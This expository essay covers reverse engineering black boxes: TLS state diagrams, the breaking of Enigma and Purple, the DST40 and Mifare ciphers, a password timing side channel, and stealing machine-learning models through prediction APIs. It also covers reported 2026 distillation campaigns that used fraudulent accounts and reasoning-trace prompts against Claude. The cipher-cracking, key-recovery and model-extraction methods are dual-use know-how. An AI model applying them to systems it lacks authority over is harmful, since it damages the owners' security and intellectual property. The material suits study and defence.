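In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll tested nine implementations of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and found new security flaws in three. The diagrams they learned had between 6 and 16 states, small enough to inspect by eye. In the diagram for Java's implementation, two paths led to the exchange of data, the normal procedure for setting up encryption and one that skipped part of it. An attacker could use the second path to make the client and the server treat the connection as secure when anyone on the line could read and alter the client's data. After a security update, de Ruiter and Poll learned a diagram of the new version and confirmed that the second path was gone.

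Each implementation had a different diagram, so the diagrams could also help identify which software a server runs. *Fingerprinting TLS Implementations Using Model Learning* (Janssen, 2021) applied this idea to more than 200 versions of two major implementations.

These results depend on the translator as well as the box. McMahon Stone and colleagues point out that de Ruiter and Poll acknowledged errors in their diagrams for two versions of the OpenSSL library, caused by a mismatch between the assumptions built into the translator and those built into the software. Someone who has only the diagram can't tell whether an odd transition comes from the translator or the software. In another of the TLS implementations, the server did not close the connection at the end of the procedure. The learner couldn't detect this from the outputs and sent tens of thousands of unnecessary queries.

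The method can also compare two black boxes. Engineers at Philips had to replace old software that started up and shut down a medical imaging system, and the new version had to behave exactly like the old one. Mathijs Schuts and colleagues learned a diagram of each version and used a program to look for a sequence on which the diagrams differed. They then tried that sequence on both versions of the software. If either version didn't match its diagram, they corrected the diagram. Otherwise the difference was real, and they changed whichever version was at fault, finding mistakes in both the old software and the new.

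### Looking for bugs before the diagram is finished

Most of these studies learn as complete a diagram as they can before checking it for problems. In 1999 Doron Peled, Moshe Vardi and Mihalis Yannakakis proposed black-box checking, which also checks every intermediate diagram. The investigator first writes down what the box must never do, such as sending a response before it has received a request. A program called a model checker then searches each new diagram for a sequence that breaks one of these rules.

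If the model checker finds such a sequence, the investigator sends it to the box. If the box breaks the rule too, the investigator has found a bug without having to finish the diagram. Otherwise, the diagram is wrong, and learning continues with the sequence as a counterexample. Conformance testing is needed only when the diagram breaks no rules. Concluding that the box has no bug requires an assumption about its number of states, but confirming a bug doesn't, because the violation was observed on the box itself.

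Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection*, measured how many queries black-box checking saves. Their 77 test machines came from Bluetooth devices, programs that use the encrypted protocols SSH and DTLS, and industrial controllers made by the Dutch company ASML. Where the full diagram could be learned, black-box checking found violations with an average of 3.4% of the queries needed to learn the diagram first and check it afterwards. Most of the saving came from conformance tests, where it needed only 1.9% as many.

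The method also worked on machines too large to learn completely. Across the 30 ASML controllers it found 94% of the violations. One controller had 3,966 states, but diagrams with an average of 29 states were enough to show that it broke 5 of its 17 rules. On a smaller group of machines, black-box checking found every violation in every repetition, with an average of 260 queries. Tests derived directly from the rules, without any learning, detected about 70% of the violations, and only about a quarter of those in every repetition.

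The test machines were simulations built from state diagrams that earlier researchers had obtained by automata learning. If the original device had a deep backdoor that the earlier learning missed, the simulation wouldn't contain it. The figures therefore measure how quickly black-box checking finds bugs that this kind of learning can detect, but they don't estimate how many bugs it misses.

Someone still has to write the rules and connect them to the learned diagram, which contains inputs and outputs but doesn't mark any state as "logged in". Marksteiner, Sjödin and Sirjani (2025), in *From Automata Learning to Model Checking*, add such labels with a table that lists which combinations of input and output turn a label on or off. In their example, a device lets a user read a file after they supply valid credentials. When the input is the credentials, the next state gets the label "authenticated"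 if the output is "OK" and loses it if the output is an error. A program applies the table to the whole diagram and then checks general rules, for example about authentication, confidentiality or levels of privilege. Marksteiner and colleagues used the same general rules for NFC, the short-range radio protocol of contactless cards, and for UDS, a protocol for diagnosing faults in cars. If the model checker reports a violation, they try the sequence of inputs that caused it on the real device, as in black-box checking.

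### Many inputs, data and time

Having many inputs is mainly a problem for conformance testing. The number of membership queries grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but the number of tests grows with $d^k$. With 200 inputs, allowing for two extra states multiplies the number of tests by 40,000, and allowing for three multiplies it by 8 million. Some of the machines in the study by Pellen and colleagues had about 200 inputs, and the researchers say they could run the standard test methods only for up to two extra steps. Black-box checking reduces the problem by using the rules to decide where to look, but it still needs conformance tests when a diagram breaks no rules.

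Messages that contain data greatly increase the number of inputs. A login message may contain any of billions of passwords, and L* would treat each as a separate input. Researchers usually have the translator group them, for example into "correct password" and "wrong password". L* then has only two inputs to try, and the translator picks an actual password to send. This can reduce a large program to a diagram with a handful of states, but it assumes that all passwords in a group have the same effect. If the programmer left in a secret master password, it belongs to the "wrong password" group, and the learner will find it only if the translator happens to send it.

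Register automata are state machines that handle some data directly, by storing values in a few registers and comparing them with later inputs. Vaandrager gives the example of a queue that holds up to two different values and refuses a new value if it is full or already contains that value. An ordinary state machine would need separate states for every pair of values, whereas a register automaton needs three states and two registers. This works because the queue only checks whether values are equal and otherwise treats them all alike. The contents of a message in an encrypted protocol also depend on calculations with keys and random numbers, which researchers generally leave to the translator.

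These diagrams record the order of inputs and outputs but not the time between them. A device that locks itself after thirty seconds without input may respond differently to the same sequence depending on how fast the learner sends it, but L* assumes that a sequence always produces the same response. Marksteiner and colleagues add timeouts to the diagram after learning it and check whether the security rules would still hold. Their result applies only to the timeouts they add, and finding the device's actual timeouts takes separate measurements.

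## Reconstructing secret ciphers and devices

Automata learners usually let the translator handle calculations that use keys, but code-breakers want to recover those calculations. L* worked on card readers but is no use here, because a chip that scrambles a 40-bit number has about a trillion possible inputs. The people who reconstructed secret ciphers started from a much smaller hypothesis class, which they took from diagrams, older machines or stolen documents.

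### Enigma

In the autumn of 1932 the Polish Cipher Bureau asked the mathematician Marian Rejewski to break Enigma, the German military cipher machine. Pressing a key sent current through a plugboard, an entry drum and three rotors to a reflector, then back by another path to light a lamp. Each rotor connected 26 contacts on one face to 26 on the other in an irregular order, one of about $4 \times 10^{26}$ possible orders. The right-hand rotor turned one step with every key press.

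Rejewski had intercepted messages and a commercial Enigma with different rotor wiring. He couldn't choose any inputs, but he could learn something about them from the operators' procedure. For each message, the operator picked three letters, enciphered them twice in a row from the day's common setting, and sent the resulting six letters first. The first and fourth letters of a message were therefore encipherments of the same unknown letter.

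Suppose the first and fourth letters of a message are d and v, and both encrypt the same unknown letter. Enigma swaps letters in pairs at each position, so the first position turns d back into the unknown letter, and the fourth turns that letter into v. Applying the two positions in turn therefore takes d to v. Other messages might show that v goes to p and p goes to f. As Rejewski recalls in *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma*, about 60 messages from one day were enough to follow all 26 letters around their loops.

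These loops show only the combined effect of two positions. Rejewski proved that they come in pairs of equal length, which leaves few ways to separate the two effects. *The Polish recovery of the Enigma Rotor wiring* works through one day for which 7,020 combinations remained for all six positions. Rejewski found the right one by guessing that lazy operators had picked letters such as aaa.

He now knew six permutations, $A_1$ to $A_6$, one for each position, and could write an equation for each:

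$$A_k = S\,H\,P^k N P^{-k}\,Q\,P^k N^{-1} P^{-k} H^{-1} S^{-1}$$

The symbols in this expression follow the path of the current from left to right. $S$ is the plugboard, $H$ the entry drum, $N$ the right-hand rotor, and $Q$ the other two rotors and the reflector, which usually stayed still for six letters. $P$ moves every letter to the next in the alphabet and accounts for the rotor's turning. The exponent −1 marks a permutation run backwards.

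Rejewski had six equations and four unknowns, but he couldn't see how to solve them. French intelligence then supplied the daily keys for September and October 1932, which gave him $S$. For $H$ he assumed the order of the keyboard, as in the commercial machine. He could then combine neighbouring equations to eliminate $Q$. If the assumptions were right, the resulting products would all have loops of the same lengths. The lengths differed, and the Bureau nearly gave up. Then he tried alphabetical order for $H$, and the first test produced the wiring of the rotor.

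The equations left 26 versions of that wiring, which differed only in how far one face of the rotor was turned against the other. To choose among them, Rejewski tried to decipher real messages, with help from a worked example in the German instructions. In October a different rotor was in the right-hand position, so the same method gave him its wiring too, and he could then work out the rest of the machine. He called the intelligence material "the decisive factor". Another method of finding the wiring was discovered later, but he considered it imperfect and laborious.

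### Purple

On 20 February 1939 the Japanese Foreign Office began to use a new machine, which American analysts called Purple, for its most secret messages. The analysts were already reading messages enciphered on its predecessor, Red, so they knew that a new machine was coming. *Preliminary Historical Report on the Solution of the "B" Machine* (Friedman, 1940) describes messages from late 1938 that authorised an expert named Okamoto to travel and put the machines into service.

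Red divided the alphabet into six letters and twenty, and replaced each letter only with another from its own group. Letter counts showed that Purple did so too, and by April 1939 the analysts could decipher the six in most messages. This let them guess the rest of some phrases. With dots for the unknown letters, one message began:

.HE.A .A.E. E...E R..E. .REQ. E.... HA.

They read this as "The Japanese government requests that". Operators also sent some messages in both Purple and a cipher that the Americans could read, and other messages quoted government documents word for word. According to *Red and Purple*, a declassified article by an intern at the US National Security Agency (NSA), the analysts obtained the plain text for parts of 15 fairly long messages in these ways.

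The twenty were harder to solve. Each message opened with one of 120 indicators, which set the starting position. Messages with the same indicator on the same day were enciphered the same way, letter for letter, but the analysts never found more than two that matched. They therefore converted messages from different days to a common form to cancel the daily plugboard change. Of a thousand or more messages, six with the same indicator were suitable. On 20 September 1940 Genevieve Grotjan found the repeated sequences in these six that allowed the analysts to break the system, and the first complete solution followed a week later.

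It took so long partly because the analysts had assumed Purple used rotors. NSA's *The Magic of Purple* (2021) describes how the engineer Leo Rosen came across a telephone stepping switch in an electrical catalogue. The switch moves through 25 positions and makes different connections in each. One switch could encipher the six, and three stages in series could encipher the twenty, with $25^3 = 15{,}625$ arrangements. Rosen built a replica, although nobody on the team had seen the original. Accounts of the timing differ. Cryptologic Bytes' *1940* (2024) says the replica decrypted messages on 27 September, while *Red and Purple* says the analysts set out to build it only after that day's solution. By April 1941 the analysts could read 99% of the intercepted traffic.

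Parts of a Purple machine found after the war show that the Japanese used three seven-layer switches per stage, where Rosen used four six-layer ones. Both designs produce the same cipher, so Rosen could not have worked out the difference from any number of messages.

Computing power cannot make up for a lack of suitable messages. In 1982 an NSA class tried modern techniques on five original messages and failed to solve Purple. One message turned out to be plain text, one was in another cipher, two were in Red, and only the remaining one may have been in Purple.

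### The DST40 car-key chip

Texas Instruments made a chip for car keys and for ExxonMobil's SpeedPass payment tags. A reader sends the chip a 40-bit challenge, and the chip encrypts it with a secret 40-bit key and returns 24 bits of the result. If the response is wrong, the immobiliser stops the car from starting. Bono, Green and colleagues (2005), in *Security Analysis of a Cryptographically-Enabled RFID Device*, reconstructed the cipher, DST40, without opening the chip. They had a rough diagram from a Texas Instruments presentation, and they bought chips on which they could set the key and, unlike Rejewski, choose any input.

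The diagram shows the challenge in a 40-bit register. In each cycle, a network of logic boxes computes a new bit from the register and the key. The register then shifts one place right, and the new bit enters on the left. After hundreds of cycles, the chip returns its response. The diagram doesn't show what the boxes compute or which bits go into them. To find out, the team needed to observe a single cycle, but the chip outputs only the final result.

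They set the key to all zeros because that key never changes, so every cycle works the same way. After one cycle, the register must contain the first 39 bits of the challenge with either a 0 or a 1 in front. They sent both possibilities as new challenges. The correct one would be one cycle ahead of the original, so its response should be the original response shifted by one place.

Neither response matched. By trial and error, the team discovered that the real chip adds two bits per cycle, which gives four candidates instead of two. At least one of the four always gave a response shifted by two places, which would happen by chance only about once in four million tries. The team could now follow the cipher from cycle to cycle, and counted 200 cycles. Further queries showed that the diagram was also wrong about how other keys change during the process.

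The team next worked out the wiring, in which sixteen small boxes feed four larger ones, which feed a final box. If two bits go through the same larger box, they can affect only one input of the final box, so trying all four combinations of the two bits gives at most two different results. A third result proves that they go through different boxes. The team repeated this test many times with the other bits held at different values, and used a similar test for the small boxes. Then they tried every combination of inputs to each box and tabulated the results. They could see which combinations made a box produce the same bit, but not whether that bit was 0 or 1. This doesn't matter, because swapping 0 and 1 in one box's output can be cancelled by adjusting the next box's table, just as rescaling a hidden unit in a neural network can be cancelled in the next layer.

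The reconstructed cipher correctly predicted the test chips' responses. To check that tags in daily use had the same cipher, the team programmed a circuit board to try every key against recorded responses from a SpeedPass tag. The board found the key in just under 11 hours, and the team used it to predict the tag's further responses. They also used a simulated chip to buy petrol and start a 2005 Ford.

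### Two routes into the Mifare Classic

The Mifare Classic is a contactless card made by the Dutch company NXP and used in systems such as London's Oyster travel card. NXP had sold more than a billion of them by 2008, when two teams described how they had reconstructed the card's cipher, CRYPTO1, which has a 48-bit key. One team worked mainly from the chip's silicon and the other from the communication between cards and readers.

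Nohl, Evans and colleagues, in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, dissolved the tag's plastic in acetone, then polished through the chip layer by layer, photographing each layer through an ordinary optical microscope. The chip has several thousand logic gates but only about 70 types of gate, so once they had marked one gate of a type, a program could find the others. They expected the cipher to need a 48-bit register, found one in a corner of the chip, and traced its connections.

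This white-box access didn't show which data enter the register or in what order. To find out, Nohl and colleagues changed the card's identity number and key together, and looked for pairs of changes that still let the card and reader authenticate each other.

Garcia, de Koning Gans and colleagues (2008), in *Dismantling MIFARE Classic*, left the chip intact. They built a device for about €40 that posed as a card and could send any numbers they chose, and they used readers whose key they could set. CRYPTO1 computes each bit of its encryption by passing part of the register through a filter function. By choosing the key and the card's numbers, the team could set the register to any value just before the first encrypted bit. They changed one bit of the register at a time. Because the reader repeated the same "random" number after every restart, a change in the first encrypted bit meant that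 the filter used the register bit they had changed. The filter uses 20 bits, every second one from bit 9 to bit 47.

A complete table for the filter's 20 inputs would have about a million entries. But CRYPTO1 resembled Hitag2, another NXP cipher whose design was already on the internet. In Hitag2, five small boxes take four bits each and feed a sixth. If CRYPTO1 was built the same way, five tables of 16 entries and one of 32 would describe its whole filter. Garcia and colleagues tested this by trying all 16 input combinations for one supposed box. They expected either 16 identical results, if the other bits happened to block the box's effect, or eight zeros and eight ones, and the results matched this.

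They took the register's feedback rule from published work on the silicon, so their reconstruction relied partly on microscopy. Nohl and colleagues, in turn, needed queries to complete theirs. They argue that a purely black-box reconstruction requires some prior understanding of the cipher's structure and statistical weaknesses in the cipher. Both chips had features that helped. DST40 has a key that makes every cycle alike, and CRYPTO1 lets an outsider set the register directly. Reconstruction from photographs of the circuit would work on a much stronger cipher.

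### Guessing the structure and fixing the details

In all four cases, a guess about the structure left few enough candidates to tell apart using messages or queries. Researchers who extract neural network weights with cryptanalytic methods do much the same when they assume an architecture.

The guesses were often wrong. Rejewski's guess about the entry drum, the guess that Purple used rotors and the guess of a single bit per cycle in DST40 were all mistakes based on a related machine or an official diagram. Rejewski and Bono's team could detect their mistakes because each guess implied a pattern that was unlikely to appear by chance, such as loops of equal length or a shifted response.

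Predicting new outputs is the final test of a reconstruction. In a cipher that scrambles its input 200 times, a mistake in one box would make most responses wrong, so even a few correct predictions are strong evidence. But they can't rule out a rare special case, such as a secret master challenge.

### Side channels

Suppose a device takes a password of eight lower-case letters and outputs only "accepted" or "refused". There are $26^8 = 208{,}827{,}064{,}576$ possible passwords, and each refusal rules out only one. But if the program compares the letters from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, a refusal takes longer when more of the opening letters are right.

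If the password is "marigold", the program rejects "aaaaaaaa" after one comparison and "maaaaaaa" after three, since the second letter is also right. An attacker tries each letter in first place, keeps the one that takes longest to be rejected, and moves on to the next place. The last letter is found when the program accepts the password. This takes at most $26 \times 8 = 208$ guesses. At ten guesses a second, that is 21 seconds, compared with up to 660 years for trying every combination. In practice the timing differences are tiny and other delays obscure them, so the attacker may have to average many repetitions of each guess.

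The attacker has to time the program as well as see its answers, so this goes beyond pure input-output inference. As with the two sorting programs, the running time depends on the implementation. Programmers can block the attack by having the program compare all eight letters every time, which changes none of its answers.

Here the attacker learns the password and treats the method of checking it as given. Bono and colleagues note that published side-channel attacks on hardware likewise tend to recover a cipher's key rather than its design.

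### Kerckhoffs's principle

In *La Cryptographie Militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. Under this rule, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, only the key has to stay secret. Designers who follow it assume the attacker knows the hypothesis class. They rely on there being too many keys to try, and on no set of responses narrowing the keys down much faster than trying them.

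The Mifare Classic failed on both counts. Nohl and colleagues calculated that 64 programmable chips could try all its keys in under 50 minutes. Garcia and colleagues recovered a key in less than a second, using one or two login attempts with a reader. The same 64 chips would take about $10^{20}$ years to try every 128-bit key.

A key is also easier to replace than a design. Bono and colleagues point out that changing the cipher in a make of car can take years, and recommend public algorithms that outside experts have examined. These take more hardware to build. CRYPTO1 takes up the space of about 400 simple logic gates, while the smallest known version of the public standard AES needed 3,400. NXP instead went to court to protect its design, but a judge refused in July 2008 to stop the publication, according to Radboud University's *Security Flaw in Mifare Classic*.

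Following Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't make a cipher strong. Enigma's designers expected it to withstand the capture of a machine, because the enemy would still lack the daily key. But once Rejewski and his colleagues had the wiring, they worked out methods for finding the daily keys. Over two weeks in early 1938, they deciphered about 75% of the Enigma material that Polish stations intercepted.

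## Copying a model's behaviour and describing it in readable form

A copy of a machine-learning model can be useful even if it makes mistakes, whereas one wrong table entry would ruin a reconstructed cipher. Suppose a spam filter misjudges 10 of 100 test emails. One copy misjudges the same 10, and another misjudges 10 different ones. Both copies are 90% accurate, like the original, but they differ in fidelity, which is the share of emails on which a copy agrees with the original. The first copy has a fidelity of 100%, and the second has 80% because it disagrees with the original on 20 emails. A thief who just wants a working spam filter could use either, but a spammer who wants to practise on a copy needs the first.

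Even the first copy may not be functionally equivalent to the original, because it may behave differently on emails outside the test. Jagielski and colleagues describe a type of small network that can return zero on almost every input. In a network with nine hidden units and inputs that can each take 256 values, the exceptions can be as rare as about one in 16.8 million. A copy that always returns zero would pass almost any random test, and finding the exceptions could take millions of queries, as with the combination lock.

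### Solving for the parameters

For some simple models, a copier can work out the parameters by algebra. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this with logistic regression, which all the online prediction services they reviewed offered at the time. Like a unit in a neural network, a logistic regression adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. It then turns the total $t$ into a probability:

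$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Anyone who sees the probability can therefore calculate the total. Suppose a box has two inputs, with unknown weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and an unknown bias $b$. Three queries give three equations:

| Input | Output $p$ | Total $t$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.119 | −2 | $b = -2$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | $b + w_1 = 0$ |
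| (0, 1) | 0.269 | −1 | $b + w_2 = -1$ |

The bias is −2 and the weights are 2 and 1. These three queries would have produced a bias and two weights even if the box contained another kind of model, so the copier needs a fourth query to test whether the assumed kind is correct. If it is, the input (1, 1) should give a total of 1 and an output of 0.731.

Copying a model with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries, regardless of how much data the owner used for training. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most in their experiments, and their copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested. At the price Google then charged, an attack would have cost less than ten cents.

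The method needs precise outputs. If the box in the example rounded to one decimal place, it would return 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3, and the copier would calculate a bias of −2.2 and weights of 2.2 and 1.35.

For neural networks, the equations are too complicated to solve directly, so Tramèr and colleagues searched for weights that reproduced the model's answers. For a network with 20 hidden units, they needed an average of 5,410 queries to reach more than 99.9% agreement with the original. Recovering the exact weights of deeper networks relies on other methods.

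Decision trees needed another approach. A decision tree applies a series of tests to an input, such as whether a person's income is above 30,000, and each final branch has its own answer and confidence score. If every branch has a different score, the score shows which branch an input reached. The attacker changes one feature of the input at a time and notes where the score changes, which reveals the thresholds in the tests. Tramèr and colleagues tried their attacks on Amazon's and BigML's live services, using models they had trained in their own accounts. Copying one logistic regression on Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and copying one decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes.

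A service can make copying harder by returning only labels. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek showed in 2005 how to copy a linear classifier from labels alone, and Tramèr and colleagues extended their algorithm to other models. Suppose the box in the example returns "yes" if the probability is at least 0.5. Starting from (0, 0), the attacker raises the first input until the label changes, then repeatedly halves the interval to find that the change happens at 1. The same search on the second input gives 2. The decision boundary is the line through these two points, so the bias and weights must be in the ratio −2 to 2 to 1. The labels don't reveal their size, because −20, 20 and 10 would give the same labels with more extreme probabilities. Ten halvings narrow an interval to about a thousandth of its length, so the attacker needs roughly 20 queries instead of three. On more complex models, the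 label-only attacks by Tramèr and colleagues took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations, but the copies still matched the originals on more than 99% of the input space.

### Training a copy on the answers

A copier can also send the box many inputs and train a surrogate model to give the same answers. Developers call this distillation and often use it on their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run. Probabilities are better training data than labels alone. If a model gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat", 0.29 for "lynx" and 0.01 for "lorry", the surrogate can learn from that one answer that "lynx" was a much closer match than "lorry".

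The copier doesn't have to query every training example. Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier that was 97.4% accurate at recognising digits in photographs of house numbers. They had the 73,257 images from the classifier's training set, but not the labels. They queried the classifier on 250 of the images and trained the surrogate partly on its own guesses for the rest. The surrogate was 95.8% accurate, slightly better than one trained only on the answers to 4,000 queries.

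High fidelity is harder to reach, partly because training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples. In another experiment, Jagielski and colleagues assumed a copier who knew the original's training images and every setting, and only had to train the same network again. On pictures of clothing, the copies agreed with the original on about 93% of the test set, even when the random choices were also the same and the only differences came from tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic. With different random choices, agreement fell to 67% on adversarial examples and 60% on random noise. Most copiers know much less about the original. According to *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024), a copier doesn't always need to know the original's architecture, but knowing it raises fidelity.

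### Accusations of distillation in 2026

People who copy large language models mostly want the models' abilities, so accuracy matters more to them than fidelity. They collect answers to prompts on the subjects they care about, along with reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. Developers often hide these traces from users, partly because a surrogate trained on them can learn how to work through a problem as well as what to answer.

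In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. Others used Claude to grade answers, which gave DeepSeek a signal for training its own models. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) followed with larger figures, this time accusing seven companies, including Xiaomi and SenseTime. The September figures in this table are as Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives them:

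| Company | Exchanges, February statement | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | accused again |
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not accused | over 3.4 million, June to July |

Anthropic published a separate figure for Alibaba before the September report. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* puts it at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, a period that overlaps with the one in the table.

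Other American developers have made similar claims. In a 12 February letter to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to extract reasoning traces from its Gemini models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. On 30 September, OpenAI said it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users and linked the campaign's core to people at Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. The same article notes that Moonshot had previously denied developing its models through distillation.

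The Chinese government also rejects the accusations. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had systematically extracted data from American models since 2024. China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the claims were groundless and that developers everywhere, including in the United States, use distillation. The state-run *Global Times* published the reply in Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026).

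Anthropic says it traced the campaigns reported in February through network addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies. Its statement doesn't include logs that outsiders could check. Several researchers pointed to a lack of evidence when American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's model Kimi K3 in July (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

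Even if the figures are right, they measure how much the companies queried Claude, not how much their models improved as a result. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact of the campaigns reported in February "very mixed", because much distillation consists of routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

According to Infobae, Anthropic's September report also accuses Moonshot of secretly forwarding about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presenting the answers as Kimi's. If so, some people who thought they were querying Kimi were querying Claude, which would matter to anyone studying Moonshot's models from outside.

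### What a copy reveals about the original

Whether a copy reveals how the original works depends on the copying method. If the original is a logistic regression, solving its equations recovers its weights. By contrast, someone who trains a surrogate chooses its architecture, and its weights are usually quite different from the original's. Even if the two agreed perfectly on ordinary inputs, they might use different information.

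For example, suppose a bank's model approves loans based only on income, and all the high earners in the copier's data own their homes while nobody else does. A surrogate that uses only home ownership will agree with the bank's model on every applicant in the data. To tell the two rules apart, the copier has to query the model about an applicant unlike those in the data, such as a high earner who rents.

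A copy can reveal facts about the original even if its weights are different. Tramèr and colleagues copied a model that recognised the faces of 40 people and had 412,160 parameters. They used only 41,216 equations, far too few to determine the parameters, but the copy's probabilities were very close to the original's. They then used white-box methods on the copy to reconstruct all 40 faces. The reconstructions looked the same as those made from the original, and the attack took about a twentieth of the queries needed to reconstruct the faces directly.

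### Surrogates as explanations

Some surrogates are meant to be read. An auditor might train a small decision tree on a lending model's answers and use the tree's questions as a summary of the model. The summary needs a fidelity figure, which measures how often the tree agrees with the model. Even a tree that agrees on 98% of applicants could leave out an important rule that affects only the other 2%.

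Other methods explain one decision at a time. The best known is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016. LIME creates many altered versions of the input, queries the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the answers, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The formula's coefficients serve as the explanation. For example, if income has a large positive coefficient, a slightly higher income would have raised the score.

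Such an explanation can be correct near one input and wrong elsewhere. Suppose a box multiplies its two inputs. At (3, 1), raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1, while raising the second by 0.1 raises it by 0.3. A linear formula fitted near that point therefore gives the second input three times the weight of the first. Near (1, 3), the weights are reversed. Both formulas are accurate close to the points where they were fitted, but neither shows that the box multiplies.

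The result also depends on how much the altered versions differ from the original input. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns at least 30,000. For an applicant who earns 40,000, small changes in income don't affect the decision, so income gets a coefficient of zero. Changes large enough to take income below 30,000 give it a positive coefficient. A low coefficient therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't use an input.

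Changing inputs independently can also produce combinations that no real applicant has, such as an age of 20 and 30 years of work experience. The model's answers to these queries may have little to do with how it treats real people, and an operator who can recognise the queries can answer them differently to make the explanation misleading.

### Finding a program that fits

A program is another kind of readable description. In program synthesis from examples, a computer searches for a program that produces the right output for each given input. The best-known application is Flash Fill, which Microsoft added to Excel in 2013. A user who has a column of full names types the initials for one or two of them, and Excel works out a rule and fills in the rest.

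The search needs a hypothesis class, which is usually a small programming language. Suppose a box turns the list [3, 1, 2] into 3. It might return the first number, the largest number or the length of the list. The query [1, 5] separates these rules, which give 1, 5 and 2 respectively. If the box returns 5, "the largest number" still fits, but so does "the last number, unless the list has three items". Synthesis programs commonly choose the shortest program that fits, which would exclude the longer rule here. That choice relies on an assumption about the box, which more examples can't remove altogether.

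Long programs are hard to find because the number of candidates grows quickly with length. With 20 basic operations available at each step, there are 8,000 sequences of three operations and 64 million of six. Synthesis programs save time by discarding partial programs that can't lead to the right output, and by treating programs that give the same outputs on all the examples as one. Even if the search succeeds, the program it finds may use a different algorithm from the one in the box, as with the two sorting programs.

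### Language models as reverse engineers

A language model can propose rules without searching through a fixed list of programs. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, tested how well this works, mainly with GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. They used three types of box:

- Short programs that operate on lists of numbers, for example by picking out the third number.
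- Formal languages, which are rules for strings of letters, such as "some number of As followed by the same number of Bs".
- Equations from economics that calculate how useful a basket of goods is to a buyer. The box reports which of two baskets is more useful, and the investigator has to work out the equation's parameters.

In the first experiment, GPT-4o received between 2 and 100 randomly chosen observations and had to infer and describe the rule. For the programs and languages, another version of GPT-4o graded the description against the true rule. For the equations, Geng and colleagues measured the error in the parameters. They compared the results with Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each candidate rule and updates it after every observation.

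GPT-4o started ahead of Bayesian inference on the programs and languages, perhaps because it had seen similar rules in training. But it stopped improving after about 10 observations, while Bayesian inference kept improving on all three types of box. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian inference, because earlier researchers had developed its algorithms for these types of problem, but GPT-4o's failure to benefit from another 90 observations is still a weakness.

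In the second experiment, GPT-4o started with 10 observations and could then send up to 50 queries. The queries improved its results on all three types of box. In one case, the rule was some number of As, followed by the same number of Bs and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o's first hypothesis allowed the numbers of As and Bs to vary independently. It tried AABBBCCCC, which the box rejected, and AABBCCCC, which the box accepted. It then proposed the correct rule and confirmed it with ABCC.

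The improvement could have come from more informative data or from the process of choosing the queries. To find out which, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o a finished record of the same queries and answers, and it did worse than when it had chosen the queries itself. Meta's Llama 3.3 did little or no better with GPT-4o's record than with random observations, and worse than with its own queries. Bayesian inference would give the same result from a record no matter who had chosen the queries. However, the record left out the analysis GPT-4o had written along the way, so the advantage may have come more from this analysis than from choosing the queries.

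GPT-4o's scores depended on how it analysed the data. When it could examine the observations freely and state a hypothesis once every five queries, its average score on the programs rose from 43.4 to 50.8, and on the languages from 24.1 to 34.7. When it had to write its hypothesis as Python code instead, its score on the programs fell to 19.2.

For each type of box, Geng and colleagues also examined 20 of the worst answers from the first experiment. They found two common failures, which they call overcomplication and overlooking. In overcomplication, the model reads too much into the data and proposes a needlessly elaborate rule. In overlooking, it ignores some of the observations or settles for a vague conclusion. Overcomplication accounted for 17 of the 20 failures on the programs, and overlooking for 16 of the 20 on the equations. On the languages, there were 8 cases of overcomplication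 and 11 of overlooking.

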